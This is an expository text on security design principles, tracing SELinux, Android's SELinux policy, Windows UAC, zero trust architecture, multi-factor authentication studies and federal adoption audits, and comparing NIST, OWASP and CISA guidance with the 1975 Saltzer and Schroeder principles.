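SELinux came from the NSA. The Orange Book's mandatory controls had depended on clearances and classifications. Loscocco and Smalley (2001), in *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System*, argued that these controls were too narrow because they did little for least privilege and needed trusted programs that were exempt from the rules. The NSA and a contractor, Secure Computing Corporation, therefore designed a mechanism that could enforce whatever rules a site chose. They tried it on research systems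 before the NSA built it into Linux and released the code to the public.

### Labels and rules

SELinux attaches a label to every process (a running program) and to every file, network connection and other object. A label contains a user identity, a role and a type, and sometimes a secrecy level as well. Most decisions depend on the type. The Apache web server, for example, normally runs with the type `httpd_t`, and the pages it serves have the type `httpd_sys_content_t`. A type enforcement rule connects them:

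`allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t:file { getattr open read };`

An SELinux rule can let the web server open and read a page and look up its details, but not change it. SELinux refuses anything that no rule allows, which is a fail-safe default. Even a process running as root can do only what the rules for its type permit.

Searching the policy takes time, so the kernel keeps recent decisions in a cache, a kind of shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. To avoid applying outdated decisions, SELinux checks the cache at every read and write, not only when a program opens a file, and resets the cache when the policy changes. In the 2001 version, however, a program that had mapped a file into its own memory could keep using the file after a policy change revoked its access.

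### One refused request

Red Hat's *Using SELinux* gives a web server's access to files in users' home directories as a typical example of what SELinux controls. Suppose Alice keeps `taxes.txt` in her home directory on a machine that also runs a website, and she has carelessly let everyone on the machine read it. A flaw in the web server lets a stranger request files outside the website's folder by putting `../` in the address.

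1. The web server asks the kernel to open `/home/alice/taxes.txt`.
2. The kernel checks the ordinary permissions, which Alice controls. They let everyone read the file, so the request passes. If they had not, the kernel would have refused without consulting SELinux.
3. SELinux looks in its cache for the web server's type, `httpd_t`, together with the file's type, `user_home_t`.
4. If the cache has no entry, SELinux searches the policy. It finds no rule that lets `httpd_t` read `user_home_t`, so the answer is no.
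5. The kernel returns "permission denied" to the web server and records the refusal in a log.

SELinux checks the directories on the path in the same way, so it may refuse access even earlier. The attacker can still read anything the web server is supposed to read, and Red Hat accepts that SELinux can't block this type of attack completely.

Step 5 happens only in enforcing mode. In permissive mode, SELinux logs the refusal but allows the access, so administrators can find out what a policy would break. They can also disable SELinux altogether.

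The error message in step 5 is the same one that an ordinary permissions failure produces. An administrator who wants the website to publish pages from home directories will check the permissions, find them correct, and have no obvious reason to suspect SELinux. Turning on the `httpd_enable_homedirs` switch fixes the problem, which is easy once you know the switch exists.

### Speed was not the main problem

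Loscocco and Smalley compared Linux with and without SELinux on a 333 MHz computer, except for the web server test, which used a slower machine.

| Task | Without SELinux | With SELinux | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or write one byte | 1.45 microseconds | 1.93 microseconds | 33% |
| Open and close a file | 11.0 microseconds | 14.0 microseconds | 27% |
| Create a process | 499 microseconds | 505 microseconds | 1% |
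| Compile the Linux kernel | 11 min 14 s | 11 min 15 s | 0% |
| Serve web pages | 8.29 megabits a second | 8.28 megabits a second | 0% |

The 33% slowdown on tiny reads adds less than half a microsecond to each, so a program would have to make 100,000 of them a second to lose about 5% of its time. The web result is weaker than it looks, because the network cable could carry only ten megabits a second and may have limited the speed of both versions. The compilation test doesn't have this problem.

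Smalley and Craig (2013), in *Security Enhanced (SE) Android*, ran a standard benchmark on an Android phone 200 times with SELinux and 200 times without. The average scores were 4,165 and 4,173, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Red Hat's *Disabling SELinux* still allows disabling it, as an exception, on performance-sensitive systems where weaker security poses no significant risk, but most complaints from administrators are not about performance.

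### Servers

Administrators complain about the SELinux policy. In 2013 the policy in Fedora, a Linux distribution sponsored by Red Hat, had 96,010 "allow" rules and 3,197 types. Distributions supply the policy ready-made, but it assumes a standard installation, and real servers differ. *TOMOYO Linux* (2026), a paper about a rival system, reports that Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency ran a survey with test subjects and concluded that adapting the policy to a web server took a lot of work. According to TechRepublic's *Why it's time to stop setting SELinux to Permissive or Disabled*, the usual outcome is that a tool fails, the administrator discovers how complicated SELinux is and switches it off in desperation, and the tool then works.

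Administrators who switch off SELinux are often following a product's instructions. cPanel, a control panel that hosting companies use to manage websites, is incompatible with SELinux, and its *How to disable SELinux* gives the steps. Cloudera's *SELinux* recommends leaving it off until a cluster of the company's data software is running. Early installation instructions for Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, included a command that put SELinux in permissive mode only until the next restart, when it could return to enforcing mode and break the cluster. Georgiev's *install-kubeadm* added a line that made the change permanent.

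Sometimes the hosting company, not the customer, switched SELinux enforcement off. Linode and Vultr did so on the Fedora servers they offered until Fedora 27, according to Ctrl blog's *Linode and Vultr no longer disables SELinux in Fedora Server*.

Figures on how many people turned SELinux off are scarce, and the best-known are easy to misread. Fedora's hardware survey showed SELinux enabled on 94% of Fedora 8 computers, but on only 46.7% of all 347,347 registered computers in February 2008. One user on a Fedora mailing list took the lower figure to mean that more people disliked SELinux than liked it. Morris (2008), in *SELinux smolt stats*, replied that the survey had collected SELinux data only since Fedora 8, so the total included older systems that had never reported any.

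Morris, an SELinux developer, also distrusted the 94% figure. It might not separate enforcing from permissive mode, and a computer that reported once, soon after installation, might not report again if its owner later turned SELinux off. Many Fedora users ran ordinary desktops, which were less likely than servers to run software that conflicts with SELinux. The figure is therefore decent evidence that most people keep a default at first, but weak evidence about servers that have been running for several years.

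### Android

Smalley and Craig of the NSA set out to put SELinux on Android phones without users or app developers noticing. Fedora's policy was too large and assumed a different system, so they wrote a new one with 1,251 "allow" rules. It put each Android system service in its own domain (the type of a process) and separated apps from one another automatically, so app developers didn't have to write any rules.

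| | Android policy, 2013 | Fedora policy |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 71K | 4,828K |
| Domains | 39 | 702 |
| Unconfined domains | 3 | 61 |
| "Allow" rules | 1,251 | 96,010 |

A process in an unconfined domain has every permission, so SELinux does not restrict it. None of Android's unconfined domains was for apps. Much of the difference in size between Fedora's policy and Android's comes from what each system has to support. Fedora's policy must cover mail servers, databases and whatever else an administrator might install, while a phone has a fixed set of system services and treats most apps alike.

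Android 4.3 introduced SELinux in permissive mode in July 2013, and Android 4.4 began enforcing it on 31 October, according to Smalley (2014). Android 4.4 enforced the rules only for a few important services, and Android 5.0 extended enforcement to everything a year later.

### Would it have stopped real attacks?

Smalley and Craig tested their policy against seven published exploits that gave an attacker root on Android. They wrote the policy before reading about any of the exploits, so they could not have fitted the rules to the attacks.

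| Exploit | What it attacked | Result with SELinux |
|---|---|---|
| GingerBreak | Service that mounts storage | Blocked at several steps |
| Exploid | Service that manages devices | Blocked in at least two ways |
| Zimperlich | Process that starts apps | Got root, but kept an app's limits |
| RageAgainstTheCage | Debugging service | Got root, but kept a user's limits |
| KillingInTheNameOf | Shared system settings | Blocked |
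| psneuter | Shared system settings | Damaged access to the settings; the root shell stayed confined |
| Mempodroid | Kernel's access to process memory | Blocked, once the program it abused had its own rules |

The GingerBreak exploit shows how the protections overlap. SELinux stopped it from reading information about its target, so Smalley and Craig manually allowed that step and ran the exploit again. SELinux then blocked it from opening the kind of connection it needed. They kept allowing each step until the exploit got a root shell, but the shell still had no administrator's powers.

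They also studied flaws in three apps. One of them, Skype, had stored users' chat logs and contacts in files that any app could read or change. Discretionary permissions depend on every developer setting them correctly. Under the mandatory rules, other apps could not read Skype's files even though the files' permissions were wrong.

Ten known cases, chosen by the people who built the defence, can't show what share of future attacks it would stop. Six of the seven root exploits also went through privileged services or their settings, where SELinux is strongest. Smalley and Craig wrote that SELinux can't in general stop attacks on kernel flaws, since the kernel enforces its rules. Researchers later turned to the kernel. Jeff Vander Stoep of Google reported that kernel flaws rose from 4% of Android's security bugs in 2014 to 39% in 2016. Google began paying outsiders for Android bugs during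 that period, so part of the rise may come from a change in where people looked.

Android's policy also grew. By July 2017 it covered 91 object classes and 1,603 permissions, according to *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (2018). Developers commonly used a tool to turn logged refusals into new "allow" rules. This is quick, but it grants whatever access the program requested, whether or not the program needed it. Google's policy contains "neverallow" rules to catch the worst of these additions when a manufacturer builds the policy.

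### New defaults in 2025 and 2026

Several Linux distributions use AppArmor instead of SELinux. AppArmor also enforces mandatory access control, but it identifies files by their paths, which many administrators find easier than SELinux's labels. In February 2025, openSUSE switched from AppArmor to SELinux for new installations of Tumbleweed, its continuously updated distribution. *Tumbleweed Adopts SELinux as Default* (DeMaio, 2025) reports that existing installations did not change and that the aim was to confine more services by default. SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 16, the commercial relative of openSUSE, also ships with SELinux in enforcing mode and more than 440 policy modules, according to Linuxiac's *SLES 16.0 Launches with Agama Installer, SELinux, and 16 Years of Support*.

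Tumbleweed's new SELinux default broke Windows games. These games run through software that has to modify program code in memory, which SELinux blocked because attackers do the same thing. Players could fix this with one command, but only if they knew enough about SELinux to find it. openSUSE's *SELinux* (2025) describes a compromise in which installing the packaged version of the game programs Steam or Lutris now relaxes the rule automatically, while the protection stays on for everyone else.

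This serves psychological acceptability better than least privilege. The package now turns on three permissive switches, and openSUSE warns that they apply to unconfined programs in general. Installing a game therefore weakens the protection of other programs on the same computer.

Ubuntu and Debian stayed with AppArmor. In March 2026 Qualys disclosed nine flaws in AppArmor's code, some of which let an ordinary user become root. *CrackArmor* (Abbasi, 2026) traces the flaws back to 2017 and puts the number of affected systems at over 12.6 million. An attacker first needed an account on the machine (Ubuntu, *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available*). When software is installed by default on millions of computers, so are its bugs, which is one more reason for economy of mechanism.

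### Windows users and their prompts

Windows users had a simpler decision than Linux administrators, whether to run as an administrator, but they still had trouble with it. *A Black Box Tracing Technique to Identify Causes of Least Privilege Incompatibilities* (Chen, Dunagan et al., 2005) reported that most Windows users ran as administrators all the time, so an attacker who took over any of their programs took over the computer. Many applications did not work without administrator rights. In 2007 Windows Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC), which runs even an administrator's programs with ordinary rights and asks the user to approve anything that needs more.

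Sara Motiee noted in *Towards supporting users in assessing the risk in privilege elevation* that evidence about how people used privilege-elevation prompts was at first mostly anecdotal. In 2010 Motiee, Kirstie Hawkey and Konstantin Beznosov published a study in which they observed and interviewed 45 Windows users. All 45 used an administrator account, 91% did not know the benefits of an ordinary one, and 69% did not use User Account Control (UAC) correctly.

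Forty-five volunteers are too few for precise percentages, but the results are too lopsided to be due to chance. All 45 used administrator accounts, which reflects Microsoft's choices as much as theirs, because Windows made the first account on a computer an administrator and they had kept that default.

Microsoft had much more data. In October 2008 Ben Fathi, a Microsoft vice president, wrote on the Windows 7 engineering blog that users approved 89% of Vista's prompts, and he suspected that many did so from habit. Those approvals may have been right, since someone who has just started an installer ought to approve the prompt that follows. But after approving dozens of harmless prompts, people have no particular reason to stop at a harmful one.

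UAC had more effect on developers. Between August 2007 and August 2008, the number of different programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from about 775,000 to about 168,000, according to Fathi. David Cross, who managed UAC, said in 2008 that Microsoft had added it to annoy users so that they would put pressure on software makers. The data came only from people who had agreed to share it, and developers would have updated some of those programs for Vista anyway. Still, the fall suggests that a prompt can enforce least privilege even if nobody reads it.

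### Removing the button

Microsoft later tried taking the decision away from users. Office documents can contain small programs called macros, and criminals had long emailed documents containing malicious macros. Office blocked macros by default but displayed a button to enable them, and the criminals' documents told people to click it. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and remove the button. It paused the change in July after customers complained, then resumed it later that month.

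The email security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Microsoft's new fail-safe default, which blocked macros, had reached few users by June, so the block itself can't have caused most of the fall. Attackers may have moved early because they knew it was coming, and Microsoft had also turned off an older type of Excel macro in January. Over the same period, the use of compressed archives, disk images and shortcut files rose by nearly 175%. Attackers changed their methods, but these figures don't measure how many fewer people they infected.

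Customers of Amazon's cloud storage service, S3, had often exposed private files by mistake. Since April 2023, Amazon has by default blocked public access to each new storage container, called a bucket, unless the owner lifts the block. Datadog found this protection on 73% of the buckets it monitored in 2023 and 79% in 2024, but the share of buckets open to the public hardly changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%.

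This may be because the new default did not affect existing buckets, and some owners want theirs to be public to host websites. It may also be because the 2023 count came after Amazon's change, so it isn't a true "before" figure. The numbers still show that protection can spread mainly among buckets that were never exposed.

### Who does the work

People seem to keep a protection when someone else configures it. Android is weak evidence for this, because an ordinary phone owner has no setting for turning SELinux off. Fedora is better evidence, because its users could turn SELinux off, and in 2008 most of those on the latest version apparently had not.

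cPanel's customers are a counterexample. Red Hat's engineers had written a policy for the operating system, but cPanel's developers had not made their software work with it, so the administrators had to choose between the two. On a phone, one company decides which system services will run and can test them all against the policy. Nobody has that control over a server.

Manufacturers can also loosen the rules they are supposed to maintain. Makers of virtual-reality headsets start from Android's policy and add rules for their own cameras and sensors. *Virtual Reality, Real Problems* (2025) warns that mistakes in the added rules can weaken the protection without the owner's knowledge. Owners are unlikely to complain about a rule that permits too much, because nothing stops working.

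Some users, however, customise their own policies and become attached to them. When Tumbleweed switched to SELinux, the objections came particularly from people with highly customised AppArmor profiles. They are probably a small minority. *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025) reports that Schreuders and colleagues found complicated policies to be a major obstacle in user tests of SELinux and AppArmor, though Schreuders's team was also testing its own system.

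Moving the work from users to developers is not enough if developers have no reason to do it. Linux and similar operating systems let a program give up rights it doesn't need, with a few lines of code and no effort from the user. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (2024) examined the packages of four open-source operating systems and found that fewer than 1% used these features directly. Many more used them indirectly, through other software that already used them.

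## Adoption audits: zero trust and checking every request

SELinux controls what each program may do on one computer, but an organisation's files sit on many computers joined by a network. For decades, most organisations guarded mainly the edge of that network. A firewall filtered traffic from the internet, and people working elsewhere connected through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that put their computers inside the network. Many internal systems granted access to anyone connecting from inside.

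This perimeter model violates complete mediation, because one check at the entrance covers everything behind it. In the NIST guide *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) compare it to an airport, where passengers go through security once and then mix freely around the gates. An intruder who gets one employee to open a malicious attachment is already inside and can move from machine to machine. Rose and colleagues describe this lateral movement as one of the biggest challenges for federal agencies.

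### From the perimeter to BeyondCorp

An early Defense Department approach called "black core" aimed to secure each transaction instead of the network's edge. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security officers, publicised the case against relying on one fixed defence around a large network. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name "zero trust".

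Google put the idea into practice after the Operation Aurora attackers broke into its network in 2009. In *BeyondCorp* (2014), Ward and Beyer described how the company was removing its privileged internal network. In their own *BeyondCorp* paper, Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues explain that Google's system treats the office network as no safer than the public internet. Access to an application depends on the user, the device and the device's condition.

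Google reports that most of its employees use BeyondCorp every day, without a traditional VPN. This is good evidence that a very large company can work this way, but not that it suffers fewer break-ins. Google writes much of its own internal software, so it could adapt its applications to the new checks. Most organisations can't do this with software they buy.

### One request, step by step

Rose and colleagues divide the work of handling an access request among three components. When Maria in human resources tries to open the personnel database on her office laptop, for example, the policy engine decides whether to allow access, the policy administrator carries out the decision, and the policy enforcement point opens and closes the connection.

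1. A program on the laptop, called an agent, catches the request and sends it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.
2. The policy engine looks up Maria's rights, the state of her laptop, the database's own requirements and reports of current attacks. It may refuse her if the laptop lacks a security update.
3. The engine logs its decision. If it approves, the administrator sends the agent, and a gateway in front of the database, the details they need to connect, such as a network address and an encryption key for the session.
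4. The laptop and the gateway exchange encrypted data. The database communicates only with the gateway.
5. The administrator closes the connection when Maria finishes, when the session times out or when a security alert comes in.

The agent and the gateway together form the enforcement point. Maria goes through the same steps at her desk and at home.

### What it revives from 1975

In 2020, eight years after Smith considered complete mediation obsolete, NIST made a version of it central to its advice on networks. Zero trust also follows fail-safe defaults, since no connection opens until the policy engine approves it, and least privilege, since Maria gets only the access her task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder had written that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and most zero trust projects start with identity. Checking the condition of the laptop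 goes beyond the 1975 rule, which concerned only the requester's authority.

A zero-trust system resembles Anderson's reference monitor spread across a network, but it is much harder to analyse. Its policy engine may evaluate evidence with a proprietary algorithm and take in reports from outside companies, which works against economy of mechanism.

Zero trust systems also reuse earlier access decisions, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder had told designers to treat sceptically. NIST defines zero trust in terms of "per-request access decisions", but one of its basic tenets grants access per session and accepts a check made "sometime recently". A session can include thousands of requests. The gateway decides whether a user may connect to the database, and the database still has to decide which records that user may read.

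The 1975 tutorial described almost the same arrangement, in which one guard checks a list of authorised users and issues temporary tickets that simpler, faster guards accept. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that keeping the tickets consistent with the list adds complexity.

### How long a withdrawn permission survives

The modern ticket is an access token, a piece of data that a program presents with each request to show that its user has already passed the check. Suppose Maria's token lasts an hour, and her manager withdraws her access at a random moment. The token is equally likely to be at any point in its hour, so on average half of it remains:

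average survival of the old permission = token lifetime ÷ 2

Maria keeps her access for 30 minutes on average, and for more than 15 minutes three times out of four. Some programs renew tokens early to avoid interruptions. If hers renews its token after 45 minutes, the token always has between 15 and 60 minutes left, and the average rises to 37.5 minutes.

A five-minute token, renewed only when it expires, would reduce the average to two and a half minutes but require twelve times as many checks. If 10,000 employees each work online for eight hours, the policy engine would handle 960,000 renewals a day instead of 80,000.

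A thief can choose to copy the token just after Maria receives it and have the full hour to use it, so the average does not apply. Short-lived tokens also help little if the personnel office takes two days to report that an employee has left, because the engine will keep renewing the token until then.

NIST's design partly remedies this. If the policy engine withdraws its approval, the policy administrator can signal the gateway to close the connection at once, much as SELinux resets its cache when the policy changes. But a service that accepts tokens without a gateway in front of it may never receive that signal. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that immediate withdrawal can severely disrupt someone in the middle of a job.

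### Two keys for everyone

These checks don't stop an attacker who can log in as Maria. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone or a hardware key plugged into the computer. Most people now encounter separation of privilege in this form.

In 2019 Google published a year-long study of attempts to hijack its accounts. When a login looked suspicious, Google asked for further proof of identity, and the share of attacks this stopped depended on the kind of proof.

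| Second proof | Automated attacks stopped | Mass phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Hardware security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The differences come from how easily one trick can capture both the password and the second factor. A fake login page can collect the password and the code, then pass both to the real site within seconds. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar attack, in which a computer impersonates the real one to collect passwords. A hardware key defeats the fake page because it ties its response to the address of the site requesting it, so a response given to the fake site does not work on the real one.

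In 2023 Microsoft researchers estimated that MFA reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22% for business accounts, and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. In 2022 Google reported that compromises fell by half among more than 150 million people for whom it had automatically turned on two-step verification. The figures are hard to compare because Google was already challenging suspicious logins before it enrolled these users, so it had probably stopped many of the easy attacks. Both companies were also measuring their own products. Even so, Google's result is some of the best evidence that any of the ten principles reduces successful attacks, because it covers so many accounts.

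The two-key rule of 1975 allows different people to hold the keys, but with MFA, Maria holds both. MFA therefore protects the database from someone who steals her password, but not from Maria herself.

Requiring a second factor can also lock out legitimate users. In an experiment Google reported with its 2019 results, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when challenged.

### Federal deadlines

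In January 2022 OMB gave US civilian agencies until 30 September 2024 to meet a set of zero trust goals. More than two years after that deadline, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still finding gaps in their plans. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), published on 18 November, covers 22 civilian agencies. By August 2026 only five of them had addressed all the guidance GAO checked: the Departments of Transportation, Labor and Veterans Affairs, the General Services Administration, and the Social Security Administration.

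The trade press reported this under the headline *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026), but GAO had examined the agencies' plans, not whether their systems check requests properly. An agency with a good plan could therefore be poorly protected, or the reverse. The Department of Health and Human Services had no central plan because it was tracking progress across its many component agencies with a scale from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

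Some of the gaps do affect security. GAO told several agencies, including the departments of Agriculture, Education and Energy, to finish identifying the "actors" on their systems, meaning the people and programs that make requests. A policy engine can't make a sensible decision about an account that nobody has identified. According to Bracken, 13 of the 22 agencies had recorded their zero trust progress on all their most important systems, six had done so in part, and three had not done so. Officials blamed limited staff and money, among other things.

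The Defense Department set itself a later deadline, the end of September 2027, for what it calls the target level. That level consists of 91 activities, and an advanced level adds 61 more, according to FedTech's *Zero-Trust Implementation* (2026). By February 2025 the department's 58 components had completed 14% of the target-level activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (2025). The department had published its strategy 27 months earlier and had 31 months left, so it would have to work more than five times as fast to finish on time. This is a rough estimate, because planning takes up much of the early period in any such project and some activities may finish together.

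No newer percentage has come out, but there are signs that the department is behind. In November 2026, less than eleven months before the deadline, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) was still looking for a company to build a prototype of its department-wide identity system, which it called the "critical first layer" of zero trust (Mitchell 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). The same month, DISA's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, told a conference that running a zero trust network is "non-trivial" and that handing one to a military command without training its staff would not work (Harper 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*). This is a problem of psychological acceptability that affects administrators more than ordinary users.

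Surveys are weaker evidence than these audits. Security Magazine's *Progress report on federal zero trust adoption* (2022) describes a survey of 300 federal employees about their agencies' progress. General Dynamics Information Technology, a government contractor with an interest in the subject, commissioned it, and employees may not know what their agency's systems do. Market Connections and GovExec surveyed 275 federal technology and security leaders for Route Fifty's *From Policy to Practice*, which reports that only 11% had fully brought AI systems into their zero trust arrangements. That figure also calls for caution, because the survey's promotional page offers advice on closing the gap.

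### Is it only a label?

Critics complain that "zero trust" is a marketing term that companies attach to products they already sold. Rose and colleagues give this complaint some support, since they define zero trust as a set of guiding principles, not a single architecture, and list the lack of common terms as an obstacle to buying and planning it. The best reply is that zero trust now comes with specific tasks, and auditors can check whether they are finished. But an agency that completes every task may still have systems that accept anyone on the office network, which only testing would reveal.

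### A shared point of failure

A more serious objection is that every request now depends on a very large common mechanism, the policy engine and the service that confirms identities. Rose and colleagues accept that an administrator's mistake could stop an entire organisation from working, and that an attacker who controls the policy administrator could approve their own access.

In 2023, attackers who had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys used it to forge tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State Department, according to a 2024 report by the US Cyber Safety Review Board. Multi-factor authentication did not help, because a forged token stands in for a completed login. The State Department discovered the intrusion in its mail logs, so compromise recording worked where the other protections had failed.

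NIST's guide recommends logging every change to the policy engine's configuration and running copies of the enforcement system in several places. Copies protect against failures and overload attacks, but not against a stolen key, which every copy would accept. The old firewall was also a shared point of failure, and an intruder who got past it often faced few further checks. Zero trust stops many more ordinary intrusions, but a failure at one identity provider can affect many organisations at once.

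### Systems that cannot take part

Some old databases and machines can't communicate with a gateway of their own. NIST's guide suggests putting a group of them behind one gateway, which may let people see systems in the group that they have no right to use. This is the perimeter model applied to a smaller area. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter security.

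In April 2025 the DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the Defense Department had not finished its zero trust policies for weapon systems and for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Civilian agencies have trouble even listing such devices. OMB wanted inventories of networked devices by September 2024, but GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) reports that two years later only 15 of 22 agencies had one, and only seven met all of OMB's requirements. In July 2026 attackers disrupted water utilities by changing the passwords on networked controllers, which cut the controllers off.

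## Guidance compared: what NIST, OWASP and CISA kept

Zero trust is guidance for networks, while much of the published advice on software and systems in general comes from NIST, CISA and OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a volunteer organisation concerned mainly with web software). Their lists show which of the 1975 principles experts still thought worth repeating decades later.

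### Five texts

NIST wrote three of the texts. *Engineering Principles for Information Technology Security* (Stoneburner, Hayden and Feringa, 2004) gave federal agencies 33 principles. NIST withdrew it in November 2017 in favour of a newer document, whose current edition, *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), has 30. The third text is control SA-8 in the 2020 edition of *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures, or controls, for federal agencies. SA-8 lists security design principles one by one.

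The ten principles in OWASP's *Secure Coding Principles* (2011) come from an earlier OWASP guide and from *Writing Secure Code*, by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc of Microsoft. CISA began its Secure by Design programme in April 2023, published the guidance *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, and in May 2024 added a pledge for companies to sign.

In the table, "name" means that one of the text's principles has the same name as in the 1975 paper. "Substance" means that the same requirement appears under another name or in the explanation of a principle. Everything else counts as absent. The OWASP column is based on the titles of its ten principles. CISA's three headline principles are about how a company is run, so its column covers the practices it recommends under them and the goals of the pledge.

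| Principle of 1975 | NIST 2004 | NIST 2020 (SA-8) | NIST 2022 | OWASP 2011 | CISA 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Substance: simplicity | Substance: reduced complexity | Substance: reduced complexity | Substance: keep security simple | Absent |
| Fail-safe defaults | Substance: explicit permission | Substance: secure defaults | Substance: protective defaults | Substance: secure defaults | Substance: secure by default |
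| Complete mediation | Absent | Substance: mediated access | Substance: mediated access | Absent | Absent |
| Open design | Absent | Absent | Absent | Substance: no security by obscurity | Absent |
| Separation of privilege | Substance: separation of duties | Substance: predicate permission | Substance: distributed privilege | Substance: separation of duties | Substance: multi-factor authentication |
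| Least privilege | Name | Name | Name | Name | Substance: narrow user rights |
| Least common mechanism | Absent | Name | Substance: least sharing | Absent | Absent |
| Psychological acceptability | Substance: ease of use | Substance: human factored security | Absent | Absent | Substance: fewer settings |
| Work factor | Substance: layers that add work | Substance: strength to match the threat | Absent | Absent | Absent |
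| Compromise recording | Substance: audit | Substance: accountability | Substance: anomaly detection | Absent | Substance: logs for customers |

Some of these cells are judgement calls. The 2020 entry for work factor, for example, depends on one sentence telling designers to consider the attacker's capability when choosing a mechanism's strength. Three of the five columns come from NIST, so some of the agreement between columns reflects one institution repeating its own guidance.

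Least privilege appears by name in four of the five texts, more than any other principle. Fail-safe defaults and separation of privilege appear in all five under other names. Compromise recording, which Saltzer and Schroeder doubted, appears in four, more than complete mediation or open design do.

### Old names with new meanings

Some principles changed meaning from list to list. Fail-safe defaults applied to each access decision in 1975, while the matching principle in NIST's 2022 guide applies to a product's settings when it ships. A product can ship with strict settings and still contain a routine that allows anything it has no instruction to refuse. SA-8 covers both meanings, and NIST adds a reason for the older one. In a large system, the list of conditions for granting a request is often far shorter than a complete list of reasons to refuse one, so it is easier to check.

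Least common mechanism fared worse. SA-8 defines it much as Saltzer and Schroeder did and credits Popek, but the 2022 guide treats the term as a synonym for reduced complexity. The two principles can conflict, as they did over the print service's queues.

An older OWASP page put 1975 names in brackets beside its own and matched complete mediation with "defense in depth" (several layers of protection). These are different principles, since a system with a single guard that checks every request has complete mediation but only one layer of protection. *Principles of security*, in OWASP's current developer guide, has returned to the 1975 names for complete mediation and economy of mechanism.

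*Design Principles* (Barnum and Gegick, 2009), written for a Department of Homeland Security website, listed twelve principles, six of them under their 1975 names. CISA, part of the same department, used none of those names as headings in its 2023 guidance.

### What dropped out

Open design is missing from all three NIST lists, although NIST chose the AES cipher through a public competition. The 2004 list recommends open standards, but the reason it gives is that they let products from different makers work together. The 2022 list adds the principle "minimize detectability", whose examples include camouflage and radio signals that are hard to intercept. A designer can hide a system's location and still publish its design, but the list recommends only the first.

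The 2004 list came close to reversing least common mechanism. Stoneburner and colleagues argued for moving from separate networks for each level of sensitivity to shared infrastructure, because it cost less, though they thought organisations might want to isolate their most sensitive data. In 2018, Spectre and Meltdown exposed a risk in that advice by showing that programs sharing a processor could leak data to one another.

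NIST included ease of use in its 2004 and 2020 lists but not in its 2022 list. In the 2020 text, it warned that people may disable or avoid protections that frustrate them, as many SELinux administrators had done. NIST also dropped work factor in 2022, when it advised designers not to depend on detailed knowledge of the attacker. This advice is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's doubt about work factor.

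### What the lists added

Layered defence is the most common addition to the 1975 principles. NIST justifies it in a separate control by arguing that defeating several protections increases the attacker's "work factor", a term from the 1975 paper.

The benefit of layered defenses depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose each of three layers stops nine attacks in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through all three, but if the same attacks defeat all three, one in ten does. NIST warns in SA-8 that the extra protection from similar mechanisms may be "illusory". Layers also add code and can hide problems from the people monitoring a system, so the advice conflicts with economy of mechanism.

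Accountability goes further than compromise recording. The system must record both that someone altered a file and which person or program did it, so each person and program needs a separate identity.

SA-8 also includes the principles that a protection should not cost more than the damage it could prevent and should not slow the system unnecessarily. Saltzer and Schroeder asked designers to account for any violation of their principles, and designers can cite these two additions as approved reasons for a violation.

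### Optional principles

NIST sorts federal systems into low, moderate and high impact by how much harm a breach would do, and assigns a set of controls to each level. SA-8 applies at all three levels, but each agency decides which principles to follow. The individual principles are optional additions, and NIST Mapper's *SA-8*, an outside index that marks the levels at which NIST requires each control, lists no level for any of them.

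NIST's catalogue includes nearly all the 1975 ideas, but NIST requires only some of them. Least privilege has its own control, which is required at the moderate and high levels. There are also controls for the reference monitor and covert channel analysis, which come closest to complete mediation and least common mechanism, but NIST does not require them at any level.

NIST wrote in its 2022 guide that people should not treat the guide's principles as rules to comply with or use them to judge conformance, so an auditor could not fail a system for breaking one.

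*SA-8*, a policy at Tarleton State, a public university in Texas, is an example of how such text spreads. The university copied the principles into it, changing "modularity and layering" to "modularity in layering". Under the policy, staff "should apply" the principles in proportion to each system's risks. This shows that the list reached the university, but not that anyone there redesigned a system because of it.

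### From the customer to the maker

The older guidance mostly told organisations how to cope with the software they could buy. In 2004, Stoneburner and colleagues wrote that commercial products did not protect well against sophisticated attackers, so agencies should put several controls in series and consider custom products. In 2020, NIST still expected the customer to assess the risk if a product's default settings were inadequate.

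CISA's programme placed responsibility for security on manufacturers. Cybersecurity Dive describes it as part of the Biden administration's strategy to shift the burden from users to large technology companies, though the programme relied on persuasion rather than regulation. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act later made a similar shift, enforced by fines. This was partly a return to the approach of Saltzer and Schroeder, who wrote in 1975 for the engineers who design systems.

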